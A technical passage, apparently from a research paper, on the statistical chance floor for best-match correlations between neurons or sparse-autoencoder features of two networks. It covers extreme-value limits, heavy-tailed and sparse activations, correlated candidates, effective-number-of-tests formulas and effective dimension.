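The limiting law depends on how the number of candidates grows relative to the dimension. If $d$ stays fixed while $M$ increases, the candidates eventually fill the sphere, and one of them comes arbitrarily close to the target. Translated to one target, the theorem says that the smallest angle $\theta_{\min}$ satisfies

$$P\left(M^{1/(d-1)}\,\theta_{\min} > x\right) \to \exp\left(-\kappa\, x^{d-1}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d+1)/2)} .$$

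This is a Weibull-type law, which applies when scores have an upper bound and the probability of falling within a small distance of it scales as a power of that distance. For small angles $1 - \cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so the best cosine falls short of one by an amount that shrinks like $M^{-2/(d-1)}$. In three dimensions, the typical shortfall is about 0.002 for a thousand candidates and 0.0002 for ten thousand.

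In 24 dimensions, the largest chance similarity approaches one extremely slowly. It would typically reach 0.99 only with about $3 \times 10^{20}$ candidates. Cai and colleagues saw the same difficulty in simulations with only 50 directions. The fixed-dimension law described the smallest angle well in two dimensions but poorly in 30, where the angle was not close to zero.

In high dimensions it therefore makes more sense to let $d$ grow along with $M$. If $\ln M$ becomes small compared with $d$, the best cosine tends to zero, and a Gumbel law describes its fluctuations:

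$$P\left(-d\ln(1-S_{\max}^2) - 2\ln M + \ln\ln M \le y\right) \to \exp\left(-\frac{e^{-y/2}}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\right) .$$

The earlier Gumbel results used the squared score $d\,S_{\max}^2$ in place of $-d\ln(1-S_{\max}^2)$. The two are interchangeable only if $\ln M$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. When $\ln M$ is of the same order as $\sqrt d$, the distribution of $d\,S_{\max}^2$ shifts down by about $2(\ln M)^2/d$. For 16,384 candidates, the shift is 0.06 in 3,072 dimensions and 1.5 in 128, compared with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Cai and Jiang prove the corresponding result for Pearson correlations, with the number of inputs in place of $d$.

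If $\ln M$ and $d$ grow in proportion, so that $\ln M/d$ tends to a constant $\gamma$, the best cosine tends to neither zero nor one:

$$S_{\max} \to \sqrt{1 - e^{-2\gamma}} .$$

Adding dimensions no longer makes the chance floor disappear, because the number of candidates grows fast enough to compensate. For small $\gamma$ the expression reduces to $\sqrt{2\gamma}$, the leading Gaussian formula. For 16,384 candidates in 24 dimensions, $\gamma$ is 0.40 and the limit is 0.74. The exact median was 0.70, much closer to this limit than to the Gaussian value of 0.90. If $\ln M$ grows faster than $d$, the best cosine tends to one.

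A single search has fixed $M$ and $d$, so it does not strictly belong to any of these regimes, and we must still compute its chance floor from the exact tail.

### A ceiling does not guarantee a Weibull law

Extreme-value theory classifies limits for maxima by a tail index $\xi$, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for the Gumbel law and negative for Weibull-type laws. Uniform directions in $d$ dimensions have $\xi = -2/(d-1)$, which is −1 in three dimensions, −0.087 in 24 and −0.003 in 768. The Weibull and Gumbel results do not conflict, because the limit is of Weibull type for any fixed dimension, but in 768 dimensions the index is so close to zero that it cannot be distinguished from the Gumbel value in any realistic search.

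Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, measured the index for cosine similarities from a trained image model. They studied InfoNCE, a training objective that rewards a model for giving two altered copies of one image a higher cosine than copies of different images. InfoNCE converts the cosines into probabilities with the softmax function, which they show is equivalent to assuming Gumbel noise in the scores. To test this assumption, they froze the model, kept the cosines between different images that exceeded a high threshold, and fitted a standard family of tail distributions to the amounts above the threshold. The fitted index was −0.39. The Gumbel version fitted poorly and assigned some probability to cosines above one.

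If the ceiling is one, uniform directions would need only about six dimensions to produce an index of −0.39. This doesn't mean that the network used six dimensions, because the index reflects real resemblance between images as well as chance. Two pictures of similar dogs, for example, count as different images and can have a high cosine.

Erol and colleagues also warn that a ceiling alone does not guarantee a Weibull limit. The limit is still Gumbel if the probability of a score above $x$ vanishes fast enough near the ceiling, for example like $e^{-1/(1-x)}$. In their second test, which gave mixed results, they predicted which of 511 candidates was the matching copy by blending the Gumbel-type score with one based on the distance from the ceiling. The blend weight ranges from 0 for pure Gumbel to 1 for pure Weibull, and the fitted weights averaged between 0.33 and 0.50 across three image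 collections and two network sizes. When they held the number of hard candidates at 64 but picked them from larger and larger pools, the weight rose towards 1.

That last result is expected, since the maximum from a larger search lies closer to the upper bound. For unit matching, it suggests that a tail index fitted at one dictionary width should not be reused at another. The fact that a cosine cannot exceed one is also not enough reason to choose the Weibull law.

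### What the Gumbel theorems assume about large activations

The density $g$ applies when at least one of the two lists of numbers points in a uniformly random direction. Activations over a set of inputs rarely meet this condition. Most theorems about chance correlations instead assume that a unit's activations on different inputs are independent draws from one distribution in which very large values are rare.

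The exact density also holds for some heavy-tailed lists, including those drawn from the multivariate Cauchy distribution, which has no mean and which Cai and Jiang use as an example. It holds because a single random factor scales every entry in such a list, and correlation does not depend on scale. Large values cause problems when a few of a unit's activations are enormous compared with the rest.

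A rough count shows how thin the tails must be. Scale two units $X$ and $Y$ to have mean zero and variance one. An input contributes about $XY/n$ to their correlation, so one input can match the Gaussian maximum by itself if $|XY|$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{n\ln n}$. In a search over all pairs within one set, with as many units as inputs, about $n^3/2$ combinations of a pair and an input have the opportunity to do this. The expected number that succeed is small if

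$$n^3\, P\left(|XY| > \sqrt{n\ln n}\right) \to 0 ,$$

and the six finite moments mentioned earlier are enough to ensure it. This is the condition that Liu, Lin and Shao reached in 2008. Jiang (2004), in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*, had needed more than 30 moments, but only because of one step in the proof. To bound the chance that one column correlates strongly with two others, Jiang used a lemma that requires $(a^2+1)(a^2+2)$ moments, where $a = 2$ is the limit of the scaled maximum.

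Assuming only a finite variance, Li and colleagues proved that the Gumbel limit for all pairs holds exactly when the scaled maximum tends to 2, and that either result requires finite moments of every order below six. If the tails are heavy enough to make one of these moments infinite, the leading formula for the maximum therefore fails along with the Gumbel limit.

With one target, there are only $nM$ combinations of a candidate and an input, so the requirement is weaker. If $M$ grows in proportion to $n$, the same count gives a requirement of about four moments, consistent with the limit on $M$ that Heiny and colleagues give.

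If candidates far outnumber inputs, no finite number of moments is enough to guarantee the leading formula for all pairs. Shao and Zhou (2014), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Asymptotic Distributions of Coherence*, let the logarithm of the number of units grow almost as fast as $n^\beta$. The formula then holds if and only if the average of $e^{t|X|^\alpha}$ is finite for some $t > 0$, where $\beta = \alpha/(4-\alpha)$. Tails like those of a normal distribution ($\alpha = 2$) allow any $\beta$ up to 1, while exponential tails ($\alpha = 1$) allow $\beta$ only up to 1/3. Fan and colleagues cite this result as their reason for doubting that ordinary moment conditions would be enough for their one-target theorem in searches of that size.

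Shao and Zhou also find that skewed activations raise the maximum before the Gumbel form fails altogether. Translated to one target, their correction adds about

$$\frac{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y\,(2\ln M)^{3/2}}{3\sqrt n}$$

to the centring of $n S_{\max}^2$, where $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the skewnesses of the two units. Skewness is the average cubed activation after scaling, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. Because sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, their skewness is positive and often very large.

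### Features that fire on ten inputs in a million

Suppose each feature is binary and is on for exactly 10 of a million inputs, chosen at random. Its activations never exceed one, so its moments are finite and it satisfies every moment condition above. But after scaling to variance one, its fourth moment is about $10^5$ and its sixth about $10^{10}$, compared with 3 and 15 for a normal distribution. The skewness correction would be nearly 150 times the leading term it adjusts.

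The exact answer needs only some counting. If two features share $k$ of their ten active inputs, their correlation is almost exactly $k/10$. The chance that a random candidate shares at least one input with the target is about

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001 .$$

Among 16,384 candidates, an average of 1.64 share an input with the target, and the probability that at least one does is $1 - e^{-1.64}$, or 81%. When at least one does, the best-match score is at least 0.1, whereas the Gaussian formula gives about 0.004.

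The Gaussian calculation fails even though it assumes the correct standard deviation for a single score, 0.001. Almost all of that variance comes from the one candidate in ten thousand that scores 0.1, a hundred standard deviations above zero. The maximum does not resemble a Gumbel variable either. It is 0.1 in about four searches out of five and practically zero in the rest, and it reaches 0.2 only once in about 15,000 searches.

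Features that fire more often behave better. The next table keeps a million inputs and 16,384 candidates, for which the normal distribution gives a median best match of 0.0039 in every row:

| Active inputs per feature | Average shared inputs per pair | Shared inputs in the median best match | Median best-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 0.0060 |
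| 10,000 | 100 | about 141 | 0.0041 |

The normal approximation becomes good only when unrelated features are active together on many inputs on average. Even a million inputs can be too few if the features are rarely active together.

Dictionaries contain both common and rare features, and the rare ones produce a disproportionate share of the highest chance correlations. Suppose the target is on for 10,000 of the million inputs. Among 16,384 candidates that are as common as the target, the median best score is 0.0041, as in the table. If the candidates are on for only 10 inputs each, the best one usually shares three of them with the target and scores 0.009.

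More text lowers the similarity that the best match reaches by chance. At the same firing rate, 100 million inputs would give each feature 1,000 active inputs. The median best match would then share two of them and score 0.002, which is still five times the Gaussian value but too small to matter in practice.

Chance correlations between real features can be higher than in this example, for two reasons. First, activations vary in strength. If the same input supplies half of the sum of squares for each of two features, that input alone gives them a correlation of about 0.5. Second, active tokens tend to cluster. For example, a feature for an unusual surname may fire ten times in one article and nowhere else, and an unrelated feature that also responds to that article could share several of those inputs. It is therefore worth checking how many separate documents contribute to the correlation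 when the best match is between rare features.

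## Correlated candidates and activations with few effective dimensions

The chance floors so far assume independent candidates. In a real network, several neurons in one layer may respond to nearly the same thing, and thousands may partly follow the same few patterns in the text. Near-duplicates lower the chance floor because searching through them gives fewer independent tries at a high score, but strong patterns in the text raise it because any two units that follow the same pattern will correlate.

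The effects also differ in size because, in the leading formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, duplicates reduce $M$, which appears only inside a logarithm, while shared patterns increase $\sigma$, which scales the maximum proportionally. If a dictionary of 100,000 features held ten copies each of 10,000 features, the expected maximum would fall from 4.38 to 3.85 standard deviations, or 12%. Halving the number of directions in which the activations vary would raise the expected maximum correlation by up to 41%.

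### Slepian's inequality and Berman's condition

If every unit is scaled to mean zero and variance one, the score of candidate $j$ is about $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_t b_{jt}$. If the target's activations $a_t$ are independent of the candidates and of each other, the covariance between the scores of candidates $j$ and $k$ is $\rho_{jk}/n$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two candidates. Two candidates that correlate at 0.8 therefore have chance scores that correlate at 0.8.

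David Slepian proved in 1962 how such correlations affect a maximum. Take two sets of normal scores, $A$ and $B$, in which each score has mean zero and variance one. If every correlation in $A$ is at least as large as the matching correlation in $B$, then for every $x$

$$P(S_{\max}^A \le x) \ge P(S_{\max}^B \le x) .$$

Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, give the full version of the inequality, which allows a different threshold for each score. If the scores in $B$ are independent, the inequality shows that positive correlation among candidates never raises the chance maximum, so the floor for independent candidates is an upper bound on the floor for positively correlated ones.

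The inequality requires normal scores, and negative correlations reverse it. The expected maximum of two scores is 0.56 standard deviations if they are independent and 0.80 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. The Bonferroni level remains valid with negative correlations, because the probability that at least one score passes a threshold is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

Weak correlation has no effect in the limit. For normal scores in a sequence, with correlation $r_k$ between scores $k$ places apart, Simeon Berman showed in 1964 that the Gumbel limit holds with the same centring and scale as for independent scores if

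$$r_k \ln k \to 0 .$$

*Extremal independence in discrete random systems* (2021) describes the condition as also necessary, in a certain sense. If $r_k \ln k$ tends instead to a positive constant $\gamma$, Mittal and Ylvisaker found that the limit is the sum of a Gumbel variable and an independent normal variable.

*Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) gives a condition that is easier to apply to units in a layer, since they have no natural order. The maximum of dependent normal scores, including the maximum over any large subset, stays close to its leading value for independent scores exactly when, for any fixed positive level, each score has only a bounded number of others that correlate with it above that level. This condition holds for a dictionary in which every feature has a dozen near-duplicates, but not for a layer in which all the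 neurons correlate at 0.1.

*Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (Heiny, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers searches over all pairs of units. It assumes normal scores, with correlation $r$ between pairs that share a unit and independence between pairs that don't. The correlation $r$ cannot exceed 1/2. The paper shows that for any fixed $r$ below 1/2, the maximum behaves as if all the scores were independent. Earlier proofs stopped at 1/3. At $r = 1/2$, each score is essentially the sum of two unit-level values divided by $\sqrt 2$, so the best pair consists of the two units with the highest values. For 10,000 units, the expected maximum is about 5.3 at $r = 1/2$, only slightly below the 5.6 expected for independent scores.

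### A component that every candidate shares

The simplest case of strong dependence is a set of scores that all correlate equally. If every two scores have correlation $\rho$, each can be written as

$$s_j = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right),$$

where $\theta$ and the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. The part with $\theta$ is the same for every candidate, so only the $Z_j$ compete:

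$$S_{\max} = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_j Z_j\right).$$

The expected maximum is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent scores, but the maximum is much less predictable because $\theta$ varies from one target to the next. The table gives maxima for 100,000 candidates, in standard deviations of a single score. The last two columns give the number of independent candidates that would have the same expected maximum and the same 95th percentile of the maximum, respectively.

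| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected maximum | Its standard deviation | Same expected maximum | Same 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.38 | 0.27 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.16 | 0.41 | 37,000 | 84,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 0.73 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.90 | 25 | 180 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the average maximum is the same as for 600 independent candidates, but the 5% significance threshold is the same as for 6,000. The numbers differ because the shared component greatly lowers the typical maximum but occasionally raises all 100,000 scores at once, and those searches determine the 5% threshold.

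A fairly small correlation can change the shape of the distribution. The shared part has variance $\rho$, and the Gumbel part has variance of about $1.64/(2\ln M)$. For 100,000 candidates, the two variances are equal when $\rho$ is about 0.07.

A Bonferroni threshold becomes very strict in this situation. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, show that for many tests with equal correlation $\rho$, the true error rate at nominal level $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha(1-\rho)$. Dey and Bhandari prove that the rate tends to zero for any fixed positive $\rho$ as the number of tests grows. With 100,000 candidates and $\rho = 0.5$, the 5% threshold has a true error rate of about 0.7%. Dey and Bhandari suggest the approximation $1 - \exp(-\alpha M^{-\rho/(1-\rho)})$, which gives 0.00005% for this case. That is far below both 0.7% and the 0.5% in their own simulation,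 because the approximation leaves out the variation in $\theta$. According to *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (2021), the error rate comes close to zero only at about 100 million tests.

Candidates may also fall into groups with separate shared components. *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* describes two independent, interleaved sequences of normal variables, with a correlation of 1/3 between variables in the same sequence. After suitable scaling, the overall maximum behaves like the larger of two independent normal variables. In unit matching, the best-match score would then depend mostly on which group's shared component happened to correlate more strongly with the target.

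### Formulas for the effective number of candidates

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent ones that would give the same chance maximum. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a single score is at most $x$, then

$$M_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\ln P(S_{\max} \le x)}{\ln F(x)} .$$

This definition rearranges the formula $F(x)^M$ for independent scores, and the result generally changes with $x$. *Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies* (Li and Yang, 2009) uses the same definition for the best of three related genetic tests. At a threshold that a single test passes 5% of the time, the three tests count as about 2.1 independent tests.

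The effective number can be very small when candidates overlap heavily. *Extreme-Value Analysis of Standardized Gaussian Increments* (2007) considers partial sums of independent normal variables, each rescaled to variance one. The largest of the first $n$ rescaled sums behaves like the largest of $\ln n \cdot \ln\ln n$ independent values. For a million sums this gives only about 36, although the formula is a limit and is only a rough guide at that size.

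Computing $M_{\text{eff}}$ from the definition requires the distribution of the maximum, which is what we want to find. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they test hundreds of thousands of DNA markers against one trait, because nearby markers are correlated. Their usual shortcut starts from the $M \times M$ matrix of correlations between candidates. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$ measure how much the candidates vary together along each of $M$ perpendicular directions, and they add up to $M$. The eigenvalues are all 1 if the candidates are uncorrelated, while identical candidates give one eigenvalue of $M$ and make the rest 0.

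James Cheverud and Dale Nyholt interpolate between these cases using the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (M-1)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{M}\right).$$

Li and Ji count each eigenvalue of at least 1 as one candidate and add all the fractional parts:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^M \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[\lambda_i \ge 1] + \lambda_i - \lfloor \lambda_i \rfloor \Bigr).$$

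Here $\mathbf{1}[\lambda_i \ge 1]$ is 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and $\lfloor \lambda_i \rfloor$ is the eigenvalue rounded down. An eigenvalue of 2.3 counts as 1.3, and one of 0.3 counts as 0.3. Galwey's formula uses square roots:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i} .$$

Gao and colleagues simply count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 99.5% of the total.

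Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) point out in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* that all these formulas give 1 for identical candidates and $M$ for uncorrelated ones, except that Gao's falls slightly short of $M$. Between these extremes, the formulas can disagree widely. For 100,000 candidates that all correlate at 0.5, Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gives 75,000, while the other two displayed formulas give about 50,000. The correct number for a 5% test is 6,000.

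### Whether the formulas control the error rate

Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2018), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on…?*, checked the formulas against numerical integration of the joint normal distribution. They put each estimate into the threshold for a 5% chance of at least one false positive among 1,000 two-sided tests, and then calculated the true chance:

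| Correlation among the 1,000 tests | Cheverud–Nyholt | Li–Ji | Galwey | Gao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 between all pairs | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 between neighbours, fading with distance | 3.1% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.7 within blocks of ten, 0 between blocks | 4.0% | 9.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Real markers on chromosome 22 | 3.5% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 5.7% |

With each formula, the true error rate exceeded 5% somewhere in the study. Cheverud and Nyholt's formula did not exceed it in the table, but when Halle and colleagues applied the formula to each block separately and added the results, the estimated effective number dropped from 996 to 559 and the true error rate rose to 6.9%. They conclude that methods of this kind do not in general control the error rate. One reason is that the formulas give the same effective number for every target error rate, though the true number depends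 on the target.

The formulas have done better in some other settings. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's estimates agreed well with simulations of tests on short stretches of DNA. Geneticists still use the method. For example, *Family-Based GWAS of Cognitive Endophenotypes Reveals Genetic Architecture* (2026) applies it to eight correlated measures of cognition. But a good result for one pattern of correlation is weak evidence about another, and there is no reason to expect neurons to be correlated the way neighbouring stretches of DNA are.

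Estimating the correlation matrix from too few inputs also distorts its eigenvalues. With $n$ inputs, at most $n - 1$ eigenvalues can be above zero. Even when inputs outnumber candidates, sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues out. *Large Sample Correlation Matrices* (Heiny, 2022) shows that for $M$ independent candidates the eigenvalues follow the Marčenko–Pastur law, which runs from $(1-\sqrt{M/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{M/n})^2$ if there are at least as many inputs as candidates. With equal numbers of candidates and inputs, Galwey's formula would give only 72% of the true number of independent candidates, while Cheverud and Nyholt's estimate would hardly change.

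One alternative is to fit an effective number to simulated maxima. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* warns that this assumes the maximum of dependent scores has the same form of distribution as the maximum of independent ones, and that false positives can increase if the forms differ. The last two columns of the earlier table show how badly the assumption can fail. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe a more direct method, which simulates normal scores from the correlation matrix and uses the distribution of their maximum.

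These errors matter more for a significance test than for the size of the chance floor. On the chromosome 22 data, the correct effective number was 702, and the estimates ranged from 397 to 994. Between those two estimates, the expected maximum of the equivalent number of independent scores rises from 2.97 to 3.24 standard deviations. If a single correlation has a standard deviation of 0.05, this changes the chance floor by 0.013.

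### Half the candidates correlated at 0.8

Fan and colleagues simulated a target and 1,000 candidates unrelated to it, at sample sizes of 50, 100 and 200. In one version, all the candidates were independent. In the other, 500 of them correlated with each other at 0.8 and the remaining 500 were independent. The distribution of the maximum correlation with the target differed between the two versions, but not very strongly.

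The logarithm predicts this. Even if the 500 correlated candidates contributed nothing, the search would still have 500 independent ones, and halving the number of candidates lowers the expected maximum by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.02 in the correlation at a sample size of 100. The design therefore could not have shown a large effect. Correlating all 1,000 candidates at 0.8 would have reduced the expected signed maximum by more than half.

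Because the distribution does still depend on the correlations among candidates, Fan and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate it from the data.

### Why unrelated units correlate on the same inputs

Shared inputs widen the spread of a single chance correlation, and a simple linear model gives the size of the effect.

Let $x$ be a vector that describes the input to both networks, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix over all possible text. Suppose that the target computes $a = u \cdot x$ and a candidate computes $b = v \cdot x$, where the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal numbers. The two units have unrelated weights, so neither is a counterpart of the other. With unlimited text their correlation is

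$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}} .$$

The numerator averages to zero over random weights. To find its variance, take the average over $v$ first and then over $u$:

$$E\left[(u^\top\Sigma v)^2\right] = E\left[u^\top \Sigma^2 u\right] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) ,$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each factor in the denominator averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and stays close to it if many directions contribute. Therefore

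$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho) \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{D} .$$

The $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the variances of the input along its principal directions. The number $D$, called the participation ratio, serves as the effective dimension. If $x$ varies equally in 50 directions and hardly at all in the others, $D$ is 50, as *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains to motivate the definition. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes $D$ as a softer version of a matrix's rank, because shrinking one of the 50 variances reduces $D$ gradually, whereas the rank stays at 50 until that variance reaches zero.

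The formula is exact for $D$ equal variances, because $\rho(u,v)$ is then the cosine between two random directions in $D$ dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the same variance as a baseline for comparing text embeddings.

The formula doesn't include the number of inputs because the randomness is in the weights. A finite sample adds noise, raising the variance to about $1/D + 1/n$. For an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of a chance correlation is 0.145 with 1,000 independent inputs and 0.141 with a million, so collecting a thousand times as much text would lower the chance floor by about 2%.

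### Measuring the effective dimension

A researcher can calculate $D$ without finding any eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that both traces can be written in terms of individual covariances between units. For $N$ units scaled to variance one, with an average squared correlation of $q$ between different units,

$$D = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)q} .$$

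As $N$ grows, $D$ approaches $1/q$. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, then $q$ is 0.01 and $D$ cannot exceed 100, however many neurons there are. A thousand such neurons have an effective dimension of 91. The average squared correlation $q$ equals the squared mean of the correlations plus their variance, so a few strong correlations can lower $D$ as much as many weak ones. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), which applied the measure to recordings from living brains, makes the same point about the mean and the variance.

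*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* also found that estimates from a limited number of trials tend to be too low. For roughly normal activations, the estimate $\hat D$ from $n$ independent inputs satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\hat D} \approx \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{n} .$$

With 1,000 inputs, a true effective dimension of 1,000 would therefore be estimated as 500. The right-hand side is also the variance of a chance correlation measured on $n$ inputs, so the biased estimate is the right one for a chance floor if it comes from the same number of inputs as the best-match scores. It is the wrong one if the scores come from a much larger sample.

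### Comparing redundancy with dimension

If 100,000 candidates read random directions from inputs with 50 equally strong dimensions, one candidate is expected to score above about 0.56, by the exact tail for random cosines. Cutting the number of candidates to 10,000 lowers this level to 0.50. Keeping all 100,000 but doubling the dimension to 100 lowers it to 0.41. With 50 dimensions, reaching 0.41 would require cutting the number of candidates to about 700.

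Low dimension also makes the formulas for the effective number of candidates unreliable. In this example, 100,000 units share 50 dimensions, so their activations are correlated and their correlation matrix has only 50 eigenvalues above zero, each close to 2,000. Galwey's formula therefore gives an effective number of 50, and Li and Ji's gives between 50 and 100. But the candidates' weights were drawn independently, so their scores are independent once the target is fixed, and the effective number is 100,000. A researcher who used 50 would put the level at 0.29 instead of 0.56 and would mistake chance matches for counterparts. Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gives 98,000, which leads to the right level.

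Correlation between activations is not by itself evidence that the search is smaller than it looks. Ten different neurons that all read from the same 50 dimensions give the search ten separate chances to find a high correlation, even if they correlate with each other, whereas ten copies of one neuron give it only one.

### A separate floor for each target

The variance $1/D$ is an average over targets, and individual targets can differ greatly from it. If the target's weights $u$ are fixed and only the candidate's are random, the variance of the chance correlation is

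$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho \mid u) \approx \frac{u^\top \Sigma^2 u}{(u^\top\Sigma u)\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \sum_i w_i f_i .$$

Here $f_i = \lambda_i/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the fraction of the input's variance in direction $i$, and $w_i$ is the fraction of the target's variance from that direction. If the target follows a single direction that carries a fraction $f$ of the input's variance, the chance variance is about $f$.

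The next table shows how much the floors can differ between targets in one network. It assumes 100,000 candidates, with the rest of the variance spread thinly over very many directions. The last column gives the score that one of the candidates is expected to exceed by chance.

| Variance in the target's direction | Standard deviation of a chance correlation | Level one candidate is expected to pass |
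|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.82 |

For example, a neuron that mostly tracks how common the current word is might follow a direction with 4% of the variance. We would then expect some unrelated neuron in the second network to correlate with it at about 0.66. For a neuron that follows a direction with 0.1% of the variance, a best match of 0.3 would be well above what chance produces.

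A single cut-off for the whole network therefore accepts chance matches for units that follow the strongest patterns in the text and rejects genuine but moderate matches for units that respond to minor ones. The same problem appeared with equally correlated candidates, where $\theta$ measured how well a particular target happened to fit the component that all the candidates shared.

### Where the linear model breaks down

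The participation ratio describes the variance of a chance correlation, but the maximum depends on the tail of the distribution. When one direction dominates, the ratio is a poor guide to the maximum. Suppose that half of the input's variance lies in one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 more. The participation ratio is 4.0, which implies a standard deviation of 0.50. The true standard deviation is about 0.34, because the denominator of the correlation is no longer nearly constant. The error in the maximum is larger. In four equally strong dimensions, the best of 100,000 random candidates would reach a correlation of 0.999. For a target that gets half of its variance from the dominant direction, the best match would be only about 0.69, because no candidate is likely to reproduce the other half.

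Real units are also nonlinear. Many neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum falls below a threshold, and SAE features do so on nearly every input. If the weighted sums are jointly normal, this cutoff always weakens a positive correlation, and it does so more for units that are rarely active. A correlation of 0.56 between two weighted sums becomes 0.49 between the outputs if both thresholds are at the mean. If both are three standard deviations above the mean, so that each unit is active on about 0.13% of inputs, the correlation falls to 0.09. The linear formula would then set the chance floor for sparse features much too high. More of the correlation could remain if the weighted sums have heavier tails than the normal distribution, particularly if unrelated features tend to be active on the same unusual documents.

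Finally, the derivation assumes that weights are drawn evenly from all directions, which is not true of trained networks. If the weights of both networks instead have covariance matrix $W$, the same calculation gives a chance variance of about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma W \Sigma W)/(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma W)^2$. For example, if the input's variances fall off as $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$ over 1,000 directions, evenly drawn weights give an effective dimension of 34. If training makes the weights favour each direction in proportion to its variance, the effective dimension drops to 2.5, and very high correlations between individually unmatched units become common.

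It is debatable whether such correlations should count as chance. Two networks that both learned to respond to the strongest directions in the text have something in common, though it is much less specific than a shared unit. Untrained weights give a low floor that counts this similarity as part of the match, while weights drawn with the trained covariance give a higher floor that removes it.

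## Learned dictionary features compared with random dictionaries

A researcher can check whether a dictionary's best matches exceed the chance floor by repeating the search with the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions. If these directions are drawn uniformly from the sphere, the exact cosine density predicts the results, so comparing the results with the prediction also tests the theory.

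### Two peaks in a 128-dimensional layer

An early experiment of this kind, from 2023, used a very small six-layer language model. The researchers trained six SAEs on the 128 neuron activations inside one layer. The SAEs had 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features, with the same sparsity penalty but different random starting weights. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, the researchers recorded the highest cosine similarity with any feature in a larger one.

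The scores formed two separate groups. With targets from the 1,024-feature dictionary and candidates from the 8,192-feature dictionary, one group peaked near a cosine of 1 and the other near 0.3. The researchers speculated that the upper group contained real features of the model and the lower group contained artefacts.

To test the second half of this idea, they filled two dictionaries of the same sizes with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, and ran the same search. They compared the random scores with the learned scores below 0.5. The cut-off removes almost nothing from the random set, because the best of 8,192 random candidates in 128 dimensions exceeds 0.5 less than once in 100,000 searches. The two histograms looked nearly identical.

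The researchers measured the remaining difference with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance by which scores must move to turn one histogram into the other. They generated four random sets and calculated the distance between each pair of sets, with the learned set included. The random sets were generally closer to each other than to the learned set, but all the distances were within a factor of two of each other. One random set was closer to the learned set than to another random set.

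A small distance means little if the test could not have detected a real difference. As a control, the researchers generated another random set with 16,384 candidates instead of 8,192. It was much farther from the learned set and the four original random sets than those five sets were from each other.

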